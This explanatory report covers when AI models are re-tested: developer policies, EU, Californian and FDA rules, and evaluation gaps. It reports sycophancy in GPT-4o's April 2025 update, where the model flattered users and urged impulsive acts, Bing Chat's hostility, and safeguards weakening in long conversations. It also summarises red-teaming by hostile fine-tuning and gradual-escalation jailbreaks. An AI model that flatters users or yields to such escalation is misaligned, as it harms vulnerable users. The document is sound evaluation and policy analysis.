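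Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computation a model would have taken to train without any improvements in training methods. It also planned to test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design the tests so that warning signs would appear while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from dangerous capabilities. This margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could continue safely while testers worked.

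If the danger threshold is 100 units of effective compute, a sixfold margin sets the alarm at about 17. A model just below the alarm can grow fourfold before its next test, to about 67, and remain under the threshold.

Suppose somebody discovers an enhancement worth a factor of 5. It would raise the model at 17 to 83, leaving a margin of only 1.2 times below the threshold of 100. It would raise the model at 67 to 333, more than three times the threshold. If Anthropic had made the margin fourfold, the same as the interval, the alarm would have been at 25, and the enhancement would have taken a model from just under the alarm to about 125 without further training.

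The calculation treats a gain on one benchmark as a gain in dangerous capability, which it may not be. It also applies only to enhancements that nobody knew about when the model was tested. Anthropic's definition of a dangerous model already included any model that would become dangerous with known techniques costing less than 1% as much as its training. Most of the enhancements in the table would have counted under that rule, but data cleaning, which cost about 10% as much as training, would not.

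Anthropic also scored its tests cautiously. According to Davidson and colleagues, a model passed a task if it succeeded as little as 10% of the time, and it reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. If a model already in use proved more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing uses.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold rule but extended the time limit from three months to six. A model needed a full assessment if its lead over the last fully assessed model, on automated tests in risky subjects, was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no good way to measure them. It extended the limit because testing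 every three months had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over work on better methods.

The 2024 version also dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set the number. Anthropic would instead make a case that the model was far enough from the threshold, including an informal forecast of how much its results might improve before the next assessment. The case only had to hold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This is a deployment assumption in the RAND planners' sense of "assumption", and it was vulnerable because Davidson and colleagues had found more than a dozen large advances in only a few years.

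Whether six months was too long depends on how quickly models improve. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements had been worth about 3x a year. At a steady 3x, a finished model would gain about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six, and would take about 20 months to use up a sixfold margin. But improvements don't arrive steadily, and a single technique worth 5x can appear in any week, so the longer interval is riskier than these figures suggest.

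New models improve faster because they also benefit from more computation and better training methods. Anthropic estimated the combined effect of all three at about 35x a year. At that rate, a developer's newest model gains 5.9x in six months, almost exactly the old margin, and reaches the fourfold trigger in less than five months.

Effective compute says little about what a model can do for its user. Task horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If it doubles every four months, then in six months it grows by

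2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

and in three months by about 1.7. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A developer whose best model had a horizon of 45 minutes at one assessment could have a model with a horizon of just over two hours six months later. The doubling describes a succession of models, so it matters most when a company keeps replacing the model inside a product and goes on relying on the old assessment.

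In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. The current version, from July, relies less on fixed levels and more on written arguments that a system is safe. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

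Of the twelve company policies that METR compared, nine set out when or how often to evaluate, and seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. It also criticizes companies for weakening some commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic at least published its reasons for the longer interval and for dropping the sixfold margin, so outsiders can dispute them. The reason for the longer interval seems sound to me only if the extra time produces better tests, which the policy alone cannot show.

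### Testing the worst plausible configuration

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot add a safeguard later or stop anyone from enhancing the model. Even so, developers of such open-weight models had mostly reported how often the published version refused harmful requests, although an attacker can train a model to stop refusing. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead made the most dangerous version they could and tested it, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

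The researchers took the role of an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, then trained it further in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it practiced on exercises from hacking competitions. They compared its performance with that of other open-weight models and of o3, a model that OpenAI offered only through its own servers and had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability.

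The hostile training made a large difference in biology. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It did about as well as o3 on average across four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio.

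In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. It could not help by removing refusals, because the original model had not refused these tasks. Most of that model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. Other ways of drawing out capability added at most four percentage points. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints on the hardest exercises, which used simulated networks.

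OpenAI released the weights partly because of these findings. The "worst case" they describe is the worst that one well-equipped team could achieve with one model and the techniques of August 2025. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version, though they say its capabilities were similar to those of the final one. They also list reasons why a real attacker might do better: their own specialist training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and an attacker could train the model on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. Techniques invented later can also be applied to the same weights.

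Wallace and colleagues also measured how much gpt-oss added to what people could already download. They found that it added a little in biology, and even that estimate may be too high because they did not give the rival models the same hostile training. They acknowledge that, with this kind of comparison, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking important, if each is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Anthropic had guarded against this in 2023 by leaving other companies' language models out of its baseline. Its 2024 policy compared a model's help with what an attacker could find online in 2023, a baseline that doesn't change as newer models come out.

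Tests like these overstate the risk from ordinary use. Most people who download gpt-oss will never retrain it, and very few could spend a million dollars doing so. A hospital that wants a model to summarise notes learns almost nothing from how it behaves after weeks of hostile training. A developer that assumed the worst case was likely might withhold a useful model because of something hardly anyone could do.

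But nobody can recall released weights, so the developer's single decision has to account for every later user and technique. The cost of an attack also deters fewer people than it seems, because one group can retrain the model and publish the result. People have already published versions of other open models retrained to stop refusing requests. This reply is convincing for the decision to publish weights, but a worst-case score still does not estimate how often harm will occur, which depends on how many people try and what else they need.

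The case for a safety margin is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can still add a filter or withdraw the model. There is still a case for one because thieves may copy the weights and users may get past the safeguards. For this reason, Anthropic committed in 2024 to test versions of its models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests.

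### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should publish tests of their models both without safeguards, to show what could happen if the safeguards fail, and with them, to show how well they work. They found that most companies published only one or the other. OpenAI had reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported results for versions of Claude that rarely refused, while Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards. Meta gave a brief assurance about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

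To show why both tests matter, Bowen and colleagues first gave four models chemistry questions that test for dangerous knowledge but are harmless enough for a model to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
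| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if only their knowledge is measured, although GPT-4o was far more likely to comply with harmful requests. o1 looks much like Gemini 1.5 Pro in compliance, but it had more dangerous knowledge, so it would pose a greater risk if somebody stole the weights or got past the refusals.

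The experiment illustrates the method but is too crude to rank the models. Bowen and colleagues chose their cut-offs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, arbitrarily. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the released models for both tests and relied on the chemistry questions being mild enough to avoid refusals. They measured compliance by making dangerous requests, without a sustained effort to defeat the safeguards.

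Separate results for a model with and without safeguards help a developer decide what to retest. If a customer switches off a filter, the result with safeguards no longer applies, but the result without them remains valid. A new scaffold or further fine-tuning can make both out of date. Outsiders can check only the result with safeguards unless the company gives them a version without any. Bowen and colleagues want government AI security institutes to have that access, under strict security.

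## Laws that require a new assessment after a change, 2024–2026

Anthropic could drop its sixfold safety margin because it had set the margin itself. Since 2024, legislators in the European Union (EU) and several American states have taken some decisions of this kind away from developers. They have to define which changes to an AI product invalidate its old assessment, and their definitions differ widely. The EU compares a changed high-risk system with the one that passed the original assessment. California lets the largest developers write their own criteria, and the American regulator of medical devices can approve a change in advance.

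### The EU's test for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or work as medical devices. Before release, the provider, usually the developer, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters.

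Each assessment covers an intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents (European Commission, *Article 3*). A provider thus puts many of its deployment conditions in writing. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, if it was predictable that busy nurses would stop reading an assistant's summaries, the provider should have assessed that risk before release, even if the instructions told nurses to read every one.

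The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. The law then treats the modified system as a new one, but the provider may not have to repeat every test. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, the EU's general guide to product rules lets companies skip tests on anything the modification did not affect.

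CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff start using it to judge employees for promotion, feed it attendance records, and add a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably substantial. The case is harder if the staff only lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, because no code or training data has changed but different people now get interviews. The vendor might also replace the underlying language model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate.

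The Act has no numerical threshold for such cases. CERRE recommends official guidance that lists where important changes occur: the model, its tools and instructions, its safeguards, and human oversight. This list covers most of the deployment conditions that a safety evaluation depends on, but not how long a system works unattended or how many people use it.

### Changes the provider planned in advance

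A provider can avoid a new assessment by covering a change in the first one. The European Commission's *Article 43* page states that, for systems that continue to learn after release, changes the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. For instance, a hiring system could retrain itself every month within accuracy limits that its provider had already assessed. The definition of substantial modification excludes anything "foreseen or planned", so providers of other systems can do much the same. Providers have to choose between a broad first assessment, which costs more, and a narrow one, which they or their customers may soon have to repeat.

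A planned change can still break an assumption in another maker's product. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it on the ward to set how far a patient's vital signs can worsen before it alerts the staff. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, as its approved plan allows, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the other two systems were built for the old estimates, so the unchanged ward system may now raise alarms too late or too often.

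Article 72 of the EU AI Act, on post-market monitoring, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. This can reveal unplanned changes, such as a different mix of patients, but only if the information reaches the provider. Anyone who substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes the provider of the new version, but CERRE finds no direct duty to tell the original provider.

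As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except for systems intended for public authorities. This gives providers a reason not to change old systems. The rules may also miss cases where a customer stops supervising an old system, because its design stays the same.

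### Who answers for a modified general-purpose model

A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. Providers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, such as keeping technical documentation. If another company trains the model further, regulators need to know whether that company has become the provider of a new model.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, a law firm's guide, sets out the European Commission's test. The modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission assumes a significant change if

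C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_mod is the computation used for the modification and C_orig is the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. A modifier that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of 10^25 if the model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if not. In this example, that lowers the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^24, a sixth of what it would be for a better-informed company.

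*EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, points out that anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for the modification. The threshold does not apply to the original developer, however much further it trains the model. The developer's duties continue because all its later work on the model counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

Training computation is easy to compare if both companies know their figures, but it is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. The enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed could make a model far more capable in one area while using much less than a third of the original training computation. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the threshold as indicative and the significance of the change as the real test, so a modification that used little computation might still qualify. In practice,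 a company far below the threshold has little reason to investigate further.

A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system without training a model, by giving a general-purpose assistant a high-risk purpose. One example is building a tool that sends CVs to the assistant and returns a shortlist. CERRE contrasts this with a company that gives the assistant to all its employees, some of whom start using it to compare job candidates. Nobody there has decided to deploy a hiring system, and there is no earlier assessment to compare the new use with. An agent might even start comparing candidates on its own as part of a broader task. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, draft guidelines from the Commission would extend the high-risk rules to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

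### When the Code of Practice requires an update

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they do so by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Before releasing a model, a company that signs the Code gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable.

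Measure 7.6 of the Code requires an update when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has become materially weaker. Its examples include:

- changes in the model's capabilities, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation for each answer;
- changes in how people use the model or build it into products;
- serious incidents or near misses, including those that involve similar models;
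- new findings that cast doubt on the original evaluations.

If the company itself decides to change a model on the market, it must finish the new risk assessment before it releases the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models that have not changed.

Signatories to the European Commission's Code run lighter tests, many of them automated, between full assessments. Each company can choose when to run them, based on time, training computation, user access, tools or other factors, but must justify its choice. A worrying result can lead to a full assessment. Companies also review their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it inadequate.

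The Code covers only models, but signatories should consider the software that others can foreseeably build them into. They also have to monitor models after release. At a July 2026 meeting, the AI Office told signatories that this can include analysing how people use a model, as Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports. On 2 August, the Office gained powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

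### State laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. When a developer releases a new model above this threshold, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

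The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides what counts, and must follow that framework. A developer can choose a narrow criterion, but it can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the framework. The law mainly requires disclosure, since it lets the developer choose the tests.

SB 53 also covers internal deployment. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks. This is useful because a company can give its staff a model with more tools and less supervision than the public version has, without releasing a modified version.

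New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law and also relies on a framework that each large developer writes for itself. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, whether or not the developer admits that a change was substantial, although an audit may come many months after the change.

### The medical-device plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally has to review a medical device again if its maker changes it in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Repeated review is slow for software its maker hopes to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI.

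The plan states what the maker intends to change, how it will test each change, and what the impact will be. Suppose a device looks for signs of stroke in brain scans from one manufacturer's scanners, and its maker wants to support a second manufacturer's scanners. The plan describes this change, explains how the maker will collect the new scans, retrain the model and test it, and gives the minimum accuracy that the new version must reach. It also weighs the benefits against the risks, such as lower accuracy on the first manufacturer's scanners.

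Under the plan, the maker can release the new version without another review only if it passes. The maker has to choose its tests and pass mark before seeing any results, so it cannot lower the standard to suit a disappointing version. The FDA can also object if the standard is too low.

These plans work for changes a maker can describe precisely and that keep the device within its intended use. The developer of a general-purpose model could write a similar plan for adding a particular tool or extending a time limit, but not for unforeseen uses.

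### One change under each set of rules

Suppose a company sells hospitals an assistant that reads patients' records and proposes drug doses. The assistant runs on another developer's large general-purpose model, and a doctor approves each dose before it goes to the pharmacy. Without changing the model's weights, the company then gives the assistant internet access so it can read the latest treatment guidelines, and removes the doctor's approval step.

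Removing the doctor's approval and adding internet access would almost certainly count as a substantial modification under the EU's high-risk rules. The approval was probably how the seller met the requirement for human oversight, and internet access exposes the assistant to false or hostile text. The seller would need a new conformity assessment unless the first one had covered both changes. However, these rules do not apply to medical devices until August 2028. If the seller made the changes in July 2028, the AI Act would not require a new assessment until the next significant design change. The EU's existing law on medical devices, which has its own rules for software changes, would still apply.

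The seller would not become the provider of a new general-purpose model, because it did no training. The model's original developer might learn of the change through monitoring. If it had signed the Code of Practice, it would then have to judge whether the change weakened the case in its Model Report. One hospital product probably would not weaken it. But if the same developer gave the model internet access and let it act without approval for millions of customers, it would have to finish a full assessment before release if it judged the effect material. The Code lists new tools as a possible reason for an update. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the AI Act itself links systemic risk to a model's autonomy and access to tools.

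California's law requires nothing of the seller, because the seller did not train a frontier model. If the model's developer made the change, the developer's own framework would determine whether unchanged weights with new tools and less supervision count as a "substantially modified" model. Two developers could therefore make the same change and both comply with the law, even if one published a new report and the other decided that it had not released a new version.

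In the US, the seller would probably need a new FDA review. A change control plan could cover access to a fixed set of medical websites, along with tests of that access. Removing the doctor's approval step would be much harder to cover, because the device would then act alone instead of advising a doctor.

| Rule | If the seller makes the change | If the model's developer makes it for all customers | In force in December 2026 |
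|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | New assessment, unless the first one covered the change | Silent, unless the developer's product has a high-risk purpose | No. From August 2028 for medical devices |
| EU one-third test | Silent, because there was no training | Does not apply to the original developer | Yes |
| Code of Practice | Judgement of the model's developer | New assessment before release, if the developer judges the effect material | Yes, for signatories |
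| California's SB 53 | Silent | Developer's judgement, under its published framework | Yes |
| FDA change control plan | New review, unless the plan covers the change | Silent, unless the developer makes a medical device | Yes |

### Fixed triggers or the developer's judgement

The best reason for fixed triggers is that the company deciding whether a change is important would also have to pay for the new assessment and delay its product. It may honestly persuade itself that the change is minor, as Ariane 5's engineers did when they kept a calculation that had worked before. A rule such as "reassess when the model gains internet access" makes that harder. An engineer can apply the rule without a lawyer, and a regulator can check whether the company followed it.

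Small changes strengthen this argument, because a company could add one tool a month for a year and reasonably judge each addition too minor to matter. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, which would add a fixed trigger to a system that otherwise relies on judgement.

But a fixed trigger can measure the wrong thing. The one-third test would miss the hospital assistant, which lost its main safeguard, and might apply to a company that used a great deal of computation to train a model in Welsh. Thresholds also go out of date as techniques improve, and no list of changes can be complete. If every update leads to a full assessment, companies may delay repairs that would make their products safer. CERRE warns against discouraging improvements in this way. The paper's author is an academic writing in a personal capacity, but the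 series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a comment on a draft of the Code in the German parliament's lobby register, similarly proposed updating model reports only after major shifts in a model's risk profile.

The objections are strongest against triggers that always lead to a full assessment. A trigger can instead require a short check, followed by more tests if the result is worrying. The Code's lighter tests work this way. I would set fixed triggers for a few changes that anyone can observe, such as new network access, the loss of an approval step or the removal of a filter, and let the developer judge how much testing each one needs. The seller of the hospital assistant would then have to check what happens without the doctor, even if it was sure that nothing important had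 changed.

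## The model tested and the product used, 2025–2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released a change to ChatGPT without announcing it beforehand, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Four days after the release began, the company started to withdraw it. The new version had done well on OpenAI's tests, but none of them measured its tendency to flatter people, which soon became obvious.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

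GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model in April 2025, and OpenAI had already updated its personality and helpfulness several times. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how that month's update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. The updated model praised users too much and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

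OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour a response because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually.

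Before release, OpenAI ran fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new version at length said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and its rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery.

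OpenAI went ahead with the release because users had reacted well. It finished the release on a Friday, and by Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, considers the biggest mistake to be favoring the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers' doubts, though this is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about versions that caused no trouble, so it is hard to know how seriously to take such doubts. A clearer defect was that the A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by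 flattery would therefore do well on the test.

The trial was also a poor guide to what happens over weeks of use. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI had also seen more people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Flattery can do much more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a job or cut off a relative than to someone who wants a recipe. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count, so even an uncommon use involved many people.

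OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It later developed a way to replay past conversations with a new model before release.

### Why long conversations are harder to test

In August 2025, after the family of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The Ars Technica story *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company's explanation that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

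Microsoft had run into a milder problem in February 2023, soon after it opened Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI model, to the public. In some long conversations, the assistant became hostile or declared its love for the user. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and it limited people to five turns per conversation and fifty per day. It relaxed the limits over the following weeks. A cap like this makes users' conversations more like short tests, but it also cuts off people with good reasons to talk longer.

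A long conversation is riskier than a short one even if the safeguards never weaken, because the model has more chances to fail. If it gives a bad answer 2% of the time, independently at each turn, the chance of at least one bad answer in 20 turns is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

OpenAI has admitted to a worse problem, a failure rate that rises as the conversation goes on. Many published results cannot separate this effect from that of having more attempts. Cisco, which sells network security products, found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with a single message and 24.68% of the time over several, while the rates for Anthropic's Claude models rose from 2–4% to 11–16%. With a 2.74% chance of success each, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 24% of the time. But attempts in a real conversation are not independent, since an attacker can learn from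 each reply. Testers could separate the effects by making the same request at the first turn and at the fiftieth and comparing the failure rates.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new safeguards meant to detect risk that emerges gradually. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, safe responses in tests of GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. Without the underlying rates, these figures do not show how many unsafe responses remain.

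### Anthropic's criticism of single-prompt tests

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, reduces a safety evaluation to whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. Much of the advice concerns what to count as an input. As Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model may handle the first message well and the fifth badly.

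In one of Anthropic's examples, described by Business Standard, a user says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each of his questions could be innocent, but together they suggest that he is planning a romance scam aimed at vulnerable people. A test that grades one response at a time would miss this pattern.

Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user. It responds to what the tested model writes, so the conversation can differ on every run. If the tested model responds inappropriately at any turn, it fails the whole conversation. This method is better suited to harm that builds up over several messages, but a longer test will produce a higher failure rate from the same model because each turn is another chance to fail. Results from conversations of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable. The test also adds the assumption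 that the simulated user behaves like real users.

Counting refusals can be misleading even for a single message. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score on such a test but leaves people in crisis without help, so Anthropic wants developers to measure needless refusals as well as harmful answers. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of safety benchmarks score safety as pass or fail, ignoring how severe a failure is. The paper also notes that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it causes.

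Rewording a prompt can also change the result. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers collected 56 safety claims from developers' documentation, only 29 of which could be tested by sending prompts to the model. SORRY-Bench, a well-known benchmark, had a suitable prompt for 17 of those 29, so a perfect score on it would be no evidence for the other 12. The researchers then varied the benchmark's prompts. Two models had refused more than 95% of the originals, but human reviewers confirmed 19 cases in which a model refused the original and complied with a variation. These cases contradicted six of the nine claims the researchers could check this way.

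Fixed tests are still useful. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI calls them proxies and says it is extending them to longer interactions and to more of the software that surrounds its models in use. It found that some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so the tests were a poor estimate of how often models would misbehave. But models that scored better on the tests also tended to behave better in production, which made the tests a reasonable way to compare models.

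### Which system a test result describes

An outsider would still not know which product a published result applies to, even if the test conversations were better. Users get answers from a served system, which consists of the weights plus the system prompt, filters, memory, hosting settings and the rules that route each request to a model. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night in April, it changed the served system without changing the weights. Companies that host the same open-weight model may also choose different settings.

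*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. It looked for a chain of custody, a term that lawyers use for the record of who has held a piece of evidence. For a safety evaluation, the chain has three parts:

- a version name for exactly what the evaluators tested;
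- an identifier that customers can see for the version now answering them;
- a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow the old claims.

None of the 13 providers met the full criterion. A clinic might read that the February version of a model gave safe answers to 98% of medical questions, and want to know in June whether this applies to its own assistant. It first has to find out whether the assistant still uses the February version. If the provider replaced a filter in April, the clinic also needs to know whether the provider repeated the test. Without all three parts of the chain, the 98% may apply only to a system that has since been replaced.

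The paper also reports four small experiments on working systems. One examined answers that steer a user away from a dangerous subject without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. The others compared different hosts of the open-weight model DeepSeek V3, different languages within a single deployment, and answers to the same prompts repeated over 30 days, with settings fixed to remove random variation. Behaviour varied in all these respects. The researchers could not tell why, because no public information linked the systems to a particular evaluated version.

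The experiments establish that such differences occur, but are too limited to show how common or dangerous those differences are. The audit covered only public documentation. Providers may keep better records internally or share them with regulators, but customers have to rely on what is public. An identifier would be most useful if it changed whenever any part of the served system did. Providers may not want to tell attackers how their filters work, but a version number would reveal only that a filter had changed.

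### What memory changes

Memory is the part of the served system that differs most from one user to another. An assistant with persistent memory stores facts from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, a position paper on how AI systems obtain information, represents a model's behaviour as

P_θ(d | c)

which is the probability of a decision d given a context c, for a model with weights θ. The context is everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions, retrieved documents and stored memories. Training changes θ, whereas memory changes c. An assistant can therefore treat the same user differently in March and in June even though its weights are identical.

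A test that begins with an empty memory measures how a system behaves with a new user rather than a long-standing one. Qiu distinguishes four ways in which useful information can fail to affect a decision. For example, a woman might tell an assistant in March that she is allergic to penicillin, then ask it in June about treatments for a throat infection. The system may not have stored the allergy, or may have stored it inaccurately as "dislikes antibiotics". It may have an accurate note but retrieve her restaurant preferences instead. Or the model may receive the right note and ignore it. Testing the model alone would not reveal the first three failures, because they occur in the software that supplies the context. Qiu therefore treats the model and that software together as the thing to study.

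The GPT-4o episode provided some evidence that memory affects safety. OpenAI found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. A developer could test for this effect by asking the same model the same questions with an empty memory, an ordinary one, and one full of a user's grievances. Only the memory would differ, so it would explain any consistent difference in the answers.

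Memory has one advantage over training, which is that harmful content is easier to remove. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that if a system retrieves harmful information, someone can delete the document it came from. Nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Deletion can still be hard, because someone first has to notice the problem and work out which of a user's many stored notes is causing it.

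### Hair-Trigger Alignment

Companies often update a model's weights after it has been tested, for example by fine-tuning it on a customer's documents. Fine-tuning on even harmless data can damage the model's safeguards. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (ICML 2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues cite earlier research in which overfitting a model to ten harmless examples could make it comply with harmful requests. They prove that testing only a model's responses before an update cannot guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

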